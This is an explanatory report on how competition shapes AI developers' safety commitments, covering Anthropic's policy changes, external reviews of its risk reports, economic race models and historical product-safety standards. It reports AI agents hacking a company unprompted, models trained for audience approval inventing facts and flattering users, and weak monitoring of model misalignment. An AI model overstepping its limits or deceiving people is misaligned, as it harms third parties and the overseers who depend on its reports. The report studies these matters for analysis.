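AI developers began promising to hold back dangerous models before any law required it. In September 2023, Anthropic said it would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one company could make the world less safe if the others carried on. OpenAI and Google also let some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do.

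### What a safety framework requires

In a safety framework, a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance and says what it will do if a model acquires one. Anthropic's list includes the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. Once a model can do this, the company must filter users' requests and protect the model from theft. Under a strict framework, a developer also commits not to release the model or train a stronger one until those safeguards are ready.

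Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each company chose its own thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

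The people who run a company usually also apply its framework. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership approves or rejects recommendations about safeguards, and a board committee oversees these decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. They need approval from the board, and from the trust that elects most of its directors, only when their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks other developers' models already pose.

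### The cost of stopping alone

Suppose a developer pauses for six months and a rival releases an equally capable model after two. The pause costs the developer $400 million a month in sales of its new model. From the third month, it also loses existing customers to the rival, which costs another $200 million that month and rises by $200 million each month. After six months the developer has lost $4.4 billion, $3.6 billion of it since the rival's release. But from the third month, a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can use the rival's model, so the developer takes most of the loss for little protection against misuse.

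The argument that a lone pause is pointless is weaker for accidents caused by a developer's own systems than for misuse. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. If two companies run agents like these, either could cause a serious accident, and one company can remove its share of the risk by stopping, whatever the other does.

### Anthropic's old and new wording

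Anthropic's 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. In the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safety procedures fell behind. A 2024 revision kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic promises to log and check all critical development work, attempt ambitious security projects and publish reports on the risks. It recommends that every developer also make a strong argument that nobody could use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe, even with the backing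 of a powerful state. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

The company calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Semafor reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to a statement relayed by Firstpost.

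Anthropic feared that the promise would force it to fall behind, but acknowledged that this had not yet happened when it dropped the promise. Its reasoning may be sincere, but a company interested only in revenue would also have decided to stay at the front. The old promise was useful even though it never caused a pause, because staff knew they had to finish the safeguards in time. Anthropic considers this pressure a past success of its policy and now tries to create it with public goals, which it grades itself and describes as "not hard commitments".

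The company did keep some promises that depend on what its competitors do. They concern "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
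| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case | To delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

One careless competitor close behind is enough to release Anthropic from both promises to delay. Careless competitors are easy to find. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral, though none of them is necessarily close to building such a model.

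Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some no longer saw any value in developers' safety commitments. Anthropic's promise had been a reason for employees and the public to trust it, and the company gave that up for flexibility. It revised the policy three more times by the end of May, and in October Amodei was still defending the February change.

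### OpenAI's and Google's clauses

OpenAI had added a competition clause ten months before Anthropic's change. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

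Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. The duty to announce an adjustment is a protection, because outsiders could see the change and argue about it. The condition about overall risk is a weaker protection, because OpenAI could meet it most easily when the danger is already high. Once a rival's model will help anyone build a weapon, a second model that sometimes does so adds less to the danger. If OpenAI did lower its standard, a third developer with a similar clause could cite that to justify lowering its own.

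Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states that some safeguards would effectively reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a similar one is available with few safeguards.

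Google does not list rivals' models among the factors for deciding whether its safeguards are good enough to deploy a model that could greatly accelerate AI research. This fits the difference between misuse and accidents. But for both kinds of risk, Google may accept weaker security than it recommends if it matches what others apply to similar models.

According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators. If every developer reasons this way, each can keep going because the others do, even if all of them would prefer to stop. Researchers have used formal models of AI races to study when this happens.

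### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised and released *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving rules. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

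The February policy supports the charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges. The word "quietly" is less fair, since Anthropic (2026) announced the new version in a public post and published the full text. The lobbying accusation concerns a more complicated record. Anthropic supported California's safety law for large developers, but *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill from the company that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

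The signatories disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. They include Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants developers to stop building superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also names Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, whose business is sharing open AI models. The coalition's breadth shows that many people resent the company's image, but the coalition offers no standard the company could meet. Investors were apparently not put off, as the shares rose on their first day of trading.

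Some former employees blame competition more than they blame Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". Benton thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

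### What METR could and could not confirm

Anthropic's new policy relies on regular risk reports, which outsiders can compare with the company's promises. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in a filter against chemical and biological weapons that the company had missed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

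In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

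This is limited reassurance, because models are quickly becoming more capable. If the risk is low mainly because the models are weak, it will rise as they improve unless safeguards improve too. Anthropic's original promise covered the case where safeguards fail to keep up.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions during the company's review.

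In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much more confidential data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research since the previous risk report, and such revisions make it harder for outsiders to say when a developer has reached a limit.

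According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the most informative evidence from what METR could show the public, because it could "accelerate other AI developers". Keeping such information from careless rivals may be good for safety, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers have to trust METR's judgement without seeing the reasons for it.

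### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, less than two months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic decided not to make a valuable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. It cited a leap in the model's ability to hack. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. None of the four capability thresholds in version 3.0 of its policy covered hacking, so Anthropic seems to have made this decision by its own judgement.

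In a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei later listed the delay among decisions that were "very costly to us commercially". He was arguing that Anthropic makes real sacrifices, so he had an incentive to describe the cost as high. Mowshowitz accepted that the listed decisions had cost the company a lot, but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced it to make several of them.

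Ordinary customers waited about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026 and $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. If a quarter of that increase came from the new class of models, a two-month delay cost roughly $1.5 billion. The figure could be much lower, because sales were already growing fast and some of the selected organisations may have paid for access.

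In return, defenders had time to repair their software before criminals could use the same model. How much they achieved is unclear. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Because defenders mainly need to find and fix flaws rather than exploit them, this result supports keeping the model away from attackers more clearly than it shows a benefit to the organisations that received it.

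Anthropic's lead made the restriction cheaper and more useful, because neither customers nor criminals could immediately get the same ability elsewhere. Had a rival released an equally capable model that April, Anthropic would have lost more sales and protected fewer people. The company also gained publicity, since calling a model too dangerous to release is an effective way to advertise its power. The case shows that a developer can afford to wait when it is ahead, which is also when Anthropic promises a delay under its new policy.

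### Whether joint commitments help

Developers would lose much less business by slowing down together than by slowing down alone, because customers would have no faster rival to turn to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a joint slowdown in September, after the Hugging Face attack and signs that AI was speeding up its own development. He argued that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that leaders of other large AI companies supported the call.

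Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, which Anthropic committed to immediately, outside evaluators get ongoing access much like an employee's. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that parts of the second step are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, so an agreement to delay better models could look like a cartel even if its purpose was safety.

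The White House has since brought the main American developers together in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, so the accord is not limited to AI that surpasses humans. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before those standards exist.

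Auditors could solve part of the problem. Anthropic promises to match careful competitors only if it has strong evidence that they are careful, and it has to rely largely on what they publish. An auditor could confirm that a rival's safeguards work without revealing how its models work. Auditors would need enough access and the freedom to report bad news. Anthropic recognises in its policy the danger of choosing reviewers whose income depends entirely on AI developers, but an auditor that a company hires and pays may be in that position.

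The accord also leaves out some developers that worry its signatories. SpaceX's signature covers xAI, but Mistral and DeepSeek, which also received failing grades from the Future of Life Institute, are not among the six signatories. Mistral rejects its grade, telling Axios that businesses can add their own safety controls to its openly available models, and that a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk.

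None of the measures with a deadline limits how fast a company may develop or release models. A company that hires its auditor by 31 December will have met that part of the accord even if it does not slow down. After the accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later conceded that the company could have handled the remark better.

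## Economic models and experiments on competition and safety

AI developers often blame competition when they loosen a standard. Individual cases cannot show whether they are right, because companies also differ in their founders, finances and history. Economists instead model simplified markets in which they can change one condition and work out how profit-seeking firms would respond. Competition raises safety in some of these models and lowers it in others, depending mainly on who pays for accidents and whether taking care slows a company down.

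### Harm that a company does not pay for

A company can spend too little on safety even if it has no competitors. Suppose a company spends s million dollars a year on safety and its accidents cost 100/s million. The combined cost of safety and accidents is lowest at s = 10, when each costs $10 million. If outsiders bear three quarters of the accident costs, the company bears only 25/s million and minimizes its own costs by spending $5 million on safety. Accidents then cost $20 million, and the combined cost rises from $20 million to $25 million.

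Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, argue that AI companies face this problem because many harms from AI fall on third parties, appear late or are hard to trace to their source. It is also unclear how the law will divide responsibility between the developer, the firm that built the application and the user. Competition can worsen the problem by making delays for testing more expensive.

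Some accidents hurt the company that causes them, as when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer. Competition can affect safety differently when companies bear the losses from their own mistakes.

### Tsoy's model of firms that share a provider

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied a market in which one provider sells access to an AI model and several competing firms build products on it. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Everyone tries to maximise profit, and decisions come in this order:

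1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. It bargains with each firm separately over the access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and consumer demand sets the prices.

The provider earns fees from the firms and pays for computing and its own safety training. Each firm earns sales revenue and pays the provider's fee, its production costs and the cost of any safety training it adds. Only the firms bear losses from accidents, through fines or damaged reputation.

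Safety affects a firm's costs but not consumers' demand. The cost of each unit sold, apart from the provider's charges, is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the firm adds and n is the amount the provider uses. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data helps less with a firm's particular task. The cost a would remain even with perfect training, b is the size of the avoidable accident costs, and β measures how quickly those costs fall as data is added. A safer firm has lower costs, so it charges a lower price and sells more.

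Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last step, since each player anticipates what will follow. A firm adds data until the next unit saves only as much as it costs:

βbA/(k + n^ρ)^(β+1) = λ

The price of a unit of the firm's data is λ, and A measures how much the firm's profit falls when its costs rise. If the provider has already supplied more safety than this condition requires, the firm adds none.

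Competing firms have a stronger incentive to invest in reducing accident costs than they would if they maximised their joint profit. When one travel agency reduces its accident costs, it takes some customers from the others. The agency gains these customers, but the industry as a whole does not. Each firm's incentive is therefore stronger than the industry's by a factor of (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ), where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are.

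The provider may invest too little because it bargains over fees after it has paid for the training. Suppose another $1 million of training would save the firms $1.5 million. If the provider can recover only half of that saving through higher fees, it would receive $0.75 million and lose $0.25 million. The firms would gain by paying for the training together, but each negotiates separately.

The provider invests more if it charges a fixed fee and supplies computing at cost than if it adds a profit margin to each use. The margin raises the firms' cost of selling, which leaves less profit to share. Many business customers of AI developers pay by use.

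### A numerical illustration

The figures in this example are invented. Six travel agencies sell similar products (γ = 0.75), and β is 1. The provider obtains half of any gain it bargains over, charges a fixed fee and supplies computing at cost. A batch of safety data costs the provider $1,000 and an agency $20,000. Because ρ is 0.5, n batches of the provider's general data are worth √n batches of an agency's own data to that agency, so 900 general batches are worth 30 of its own. The remaining values are set so that a safety level of 100 maximises the industry's profit.

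| | Market outcome | Best for industry profit | Best for profit and consumers' gains from buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches the provider uses | 900 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Their value to each agency, in its own batches | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Batches each agency adds | 170 | 40 | 124 |
| Safety level of each product | 200 | 100 | 184 |

An agency's incentive is four times the industry's, since (2 + 0.75 × 4)/(2 − 0.75) = 4. When β is 1, the safety level rises with the square root of the incentive, so quadrupling the incentive doubles the safety level from 100 to 200. The provider uses only a quarter of the data that would be best.

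The last column leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers, so it does not fully measure what is good for society. Competition also does not always raise safety to the level in that column. If the agencies sold less similar products (γ = 0.2) and the safety level that maximizes industry profit were still 100, they would choose about 125, while the last column would show about 141.

As more firms compete, each sells less and has less reason to pay for its own safety data. With enough firms, the provider may do all the safety training itself, because one improvement then benefits many customers.

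### What regulation changes

A minimum standard for the provider's model can reduce spending on safety without making the products safer. If a regulator required the provider in the example to use 3,600 batches, each agency would reduce its own from 170 to 140. The safety level would stay at 200, but the total cost of safety data would fall from $21.3 million to $20.4 million. Tsoy examines several other interventions.

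| Intervention | Effect on safety investment | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the firms' products | Rises if the minimum is above what firms would choose | Lower profits, and firms may stop using AI |
| Minimum standard for the provider's model | Provider invests more and firms may invest less, but the total does not fall | Provider may leave the market |
| Higher fines for accidents | Total rises if the accidents are preventable | Lower profits |
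| Subsidy for safety training | Total rises if the subsidy goes to firms that still add training, or to the provider if they do not | Public money |
| Moving some existing liability from firms to the provider | None | Provider raises its fees to cover the cost |

These results assume perfect enforcement. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one provider and one firm, weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy does not find this effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and bargaining.

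The model fits a chatbot that gives bad legal advice better than one that flatters its user. If flattery costs the firm nothing, b is zero and the firm has no reason to train it away. The model also assumes that more safety data never makes a product less useful, and it excludes catastrophes. Tsoy suggests that adding more providers would lower fees without changing investment in safety, but that extension includes no reward for releasing an AI model first.

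### Races to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model centred on the reward for finishing first. Several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

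A team receives 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if another team succeeds, and every team receives 0 after a disaster. The value e measures "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. When e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the n teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that reduces its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

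s = μ/(en)

This formula applies when μ is below en. Otherwise, teams choose complete safety. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If e falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, but five still have a 60% chance of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same reasoning to companies, where a firm that cuts safety encourages its competitors to do the same.

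If each team knows only its own capability, adding competitors can reduce the danger, because weak teams take the most risk and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the formula gives a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five. A race can become more dangerous when teams learn each other's capabilities. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, this raises the risk from 50% to 67%. This is a reason for caution about publishing how close each developer is to a breakthrough, but not an argument against disclosing safeguards.

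Competition encourages safety in Tsoy's model but risk in the race model, mainly because travel agencies win customers by having fewer costly accidents, while teams in the race win by skipping precautions. It also matters that the agencies share a market while the race has only one winner.

Real developers face both kinds of competition, so whether competition improves safety depends on the type of safety. This fits what business customers ask for, since they pay for reliability but gain little from slow precautions that protect third parties.

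Other race models include some of these costs. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that follow safety procedures are slower and pay more, but unsafe developers bear the risk of a setback themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that buyers discover a developer's carelessness and refuse its product. For example, an unsafe developer that works twice as fast as a safe rival would get two thirds of the market's benefit instead of half. If we ignore the cost of precautions and the final prize, a chance of discovery above 25% would remove that advantage. Inspections and honest reporting could therefore make a race safer even without a limit on speed.

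### How much one careful company can achieve

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why developers go too fast. Each counts only its own share of a catastrophe's cost, and each hopes to win a commercial prize from its rivals. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. Under a common rule that binds everyone, the required reduction is r, the monthly rate at which developers discount future profits. For a developer in a race it is

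Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. In the main example, N is 3, r is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. A month of delay must then reduce the total danger over the whole period by about 8.3 percentage points in a race but only 0.25 under a common rule, a difference due mostly to the prize.

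The example follows development from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the common rule's pace and two do not | Not given | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 69 months | 6% |

One developer's restraint achieves about a quarter of what the common rule does, and the other two developers also slow down somewhat. Anthropic assumed that careless rivals would set the pace when it argued for dropping its promise to pause.

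Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then chose κ so that the developers would race at the assumed speed. The calculation therefore shows how strong the prize must be to explain such a race, but it is neither a forecast nor evidence that one is under way. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the prize accounts for less than half of the extra danger, averaged over two ways of calculating its contribution.

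Gan also applies the model to the White House accord, which requires audits but does not limit speed. If audits led every developer to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. Developers would use part of the added safety to go faster. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier actions. A simple game cannot reproduce the influence of a company's lawyers, customers and board, but the result suggests that a safety policy is most likely to fail at a company that is trying to catch up.

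### The "Moloch's Bargain" experiment

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training AI models to win customers, votes or likes makes them less honest. They used two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the source. For each source, a simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, compared two texts and chose one.

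The researchers trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learned only from the text that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback did the same and also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings relied on a similar principle, though its ratings came from real users.

Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the texts for misconduct. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for rejection fine-tuning and the second for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means the trained model did no better than the original. The misconduct columns cover deceptive sales practices in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

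| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | Misconduct before training | Misconduct after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% / 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% / 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.4% / 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% / 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.0% / 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% / 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% / 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% / 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.0% / 4.8% |
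| Social media | Llama | 52.8% / 52.4% | 7.8% | 6.6% / 5.5% |

Misconduct rose in every row except the last. Populist language in campaign statements also rose by about one to three percentage points, and the models encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often in social media posts. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In a post about a bombing, a model changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

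The abstract makes the trade-off between sales and honesty look more consistent than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% means that Llama's pitch won 56.3% of comparisons in which the audience had to buy one of two products, not that total sales rose. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches. Qwen's deceptive pitches increased by a larger proportion, but it gained almost no customers.

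### How far the experiment can be trusted

The simulated audience is the experiment's greatest weakness. Its members, who included characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, could not look up a claim, return a faulty product or warn a friend. Real buyers can do all three, which gives sellers more reason not to deceive them. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented information.

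A repeat of the experiment used an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The trained models again won more often in nearly every case, and deceptive sales practices and populism increased. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. In the social media posts, disinformation fell in three of the four combinations of model and training method. The tendency towards deception therefore depended partly on the audience.

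An experiment with people supports part of the result. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to its win rate with the simulated audience. However, only 38 people made these choices, and the statistical test treated each choice as independent. Participants did not buy anything, and the experiment did not examine whether they preferred the deceptive pitches.

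The measures of misconduct were also crude. The disinformation check flagged only numbers or quantitative claims that were missing from the source, so it would count a correct figure from elsewhere as disinformation but miss a false accusation without numbers. The populism check flagged phrases such as "fight for the people", which a candidate may use honestly. Human reviewers of 100 examples mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but the model missed four of the ten texts they thought encouraged unsafe behaviour.

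The experiment also lacked a comparison with models trained on randomly chosen texts. Further training for any purpose can weaken a model's earlier safety training, so some of the decline might have occurred without competition. The results are reasonable evidence that training for approval can make a model less truthful, but they do not show that it usually does, or how large the effect would be in a commercial product.

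When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, but it allowed the sales and social media tasks.

### Predictions that companies could test

The race models predict that a developer will shorten its safety tests when it falls behind. OpenAI's revenue stalled in autumn 2026 after a poorly received model, so its next releases could help test this prediction. If OpenAI published the time between finishing each model and releasing it, outsiders could see whether the pressure reduced testing. If tests became longer and no new law or agreement explained the change, that would be evidence against the race models. Comparing one company over time is better than comparing xAI with Anthropic, because those two differ in many ways besides their position in the race.

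The White House accord is another test. If Gan is right, the companies will do more safety work in 2027 but will not release models more slowly. A marked slowdown without a common limit on speed would be evidence against that prediction, unless technical problems or a shortage of chips caused it.

Researchers could test Tsoy's account by studying companies that build on other developers' models. If it is right, when a provider improves its safety training, these companies should spend less on their own. They should also spend more when courts or regulators make them pay for accidents. If neither change affects their spending, fear of accident costs probably does not drive it.

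OpenAI, Google and Meta could test the "Moloch's Bargain" result with records they may already have. For each A/B test, a company could report whether the version users preferred made more false claims than the other version. The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 is only one example, and perhaps an unusual one. The result would not apply to ordinary product development if preferred versions were usually just as accurate. If they were usually less accurate, the company would need to measure accuracy separately and let it override users' preferences when necessary.

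## How standards were set for appliances, cars, video games and social media

In the economic models, firms take more care when they pay for accidents or when buyers can tell a careful firm from a careless one. Both conditions can be missing for a long time. Makers of electrical goods, cars, video games and social media sold their products for years before anyone outside the company set an effective standard. Fire insurers set one for electrical goods, Congress for cars, and a trade association for video games. American courts began to set one for social media in 2026.

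### Electrical goods and the fire insurers

As electricity spread through American cities in the late nineteenth century, faulty wiring and appliances started fires. These destroyed homes and sometimes spread to neighbours' homes, and fire insurers paid for much of the damage. Suppose 50 cents of better insulation would cut a lamp's chance of starting a fire from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, and the average fire does $20,000 of damage. The insulation would prevent an average of $1 of damage per lamp. But the maker pays for none of the damage and buyers cannot see the insulation, so adding it would make the lamp more expensive without making it more attractive to buyers. An insurer that covers the whole street would save that $1 per lamp, because it pays for the damage whichever house burns.

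William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector, persuaded insurers in Chicago to fund a testing laboratory and signed its first report in March 1894. The laboratory soon expanded from electricity to fire protection, and in 1901 it incorporated as Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. It published its first standard, for fire doors, in 1903. In 1906 it began a label service for products that needed frequent checks. UL tested a sample and then kept inspecting the product, so a manufacturer could not easily submit a good sample and sell something worse.

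UL assessed consumer products for the risk of shock, fire and physical injury, according to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. It did not judge whether an iron pressed shirts well. UL was willing to withhold its listing for a long time, and it listed no flat iron until 1926, when it tested one with automatic temperature control.

No general federal law requires UL's mark on household appliances, but manufacturers pay for the tests because selling without the mark is difficult. Large retailers often insist on it, since a fire could bring them lawsuits and returned goods. Building codes also create demand. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, UL helped the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' association, develop building codes. Codes in nearly every state require smoke alarms certified to a UL standard, according to UL Standards & Engagement, the non-profit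 that now writes UL's standards.

Retailers and testers can act quickly when a product is obviously dangerous. In late 2015, hoverboards (self-balancing scooters with lithium batteries) began catching fire. Amazon withdrew many models and asked sellers for proof of safety. Within months, UL published requirements for the boards' electrical systems. In February 2016, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission warned companies that it would consider boards unreasonably dangerous if they failed to meet those requirements.

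UL has a conflict of interest because it earns fees from the manufacturers whose products it judges. The risk of losing its reputation limits this problem, since a mark that insurers and building inspectors no longer trusted would be worth little to a manufacturer. It also helped that UL's founders lost money in fires. UL's testing business listed its shares in 2024, so it now has outside shareholders, although UL's non-profit organisations still control it.

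### Cars and the dispute over whether safety sells

In the 1950s, car buyers could compare engines and tail fins but had almost no way to compare their chances of surviving a crash. Ford still tried to sell safety with its 1956 models, which had stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to do less damage to the driver's chest. Buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard.

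Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many people in the industry concluded, on poor evidence, that safety doesn't sell. Chevrolet had also outsold Ford in 1955, before the safety campaign, and it had a popular new V8 engine. By commonly cited figures, about one Ford buyer in seven ordered the belts and more than two in five ordered the padding, which is respectable for new options. Ford moved its advertising back towards style and performance during the year, so nobody learned what a longer campaign would have achieved.

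In his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the lawyer Ralph Nader accused car manufacturers of neglecting known safety measures. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing. In September 1966, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, under which the federal government sets minimum standards for every new car. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards. The regulator, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), buys some cars to test and can order a recall.

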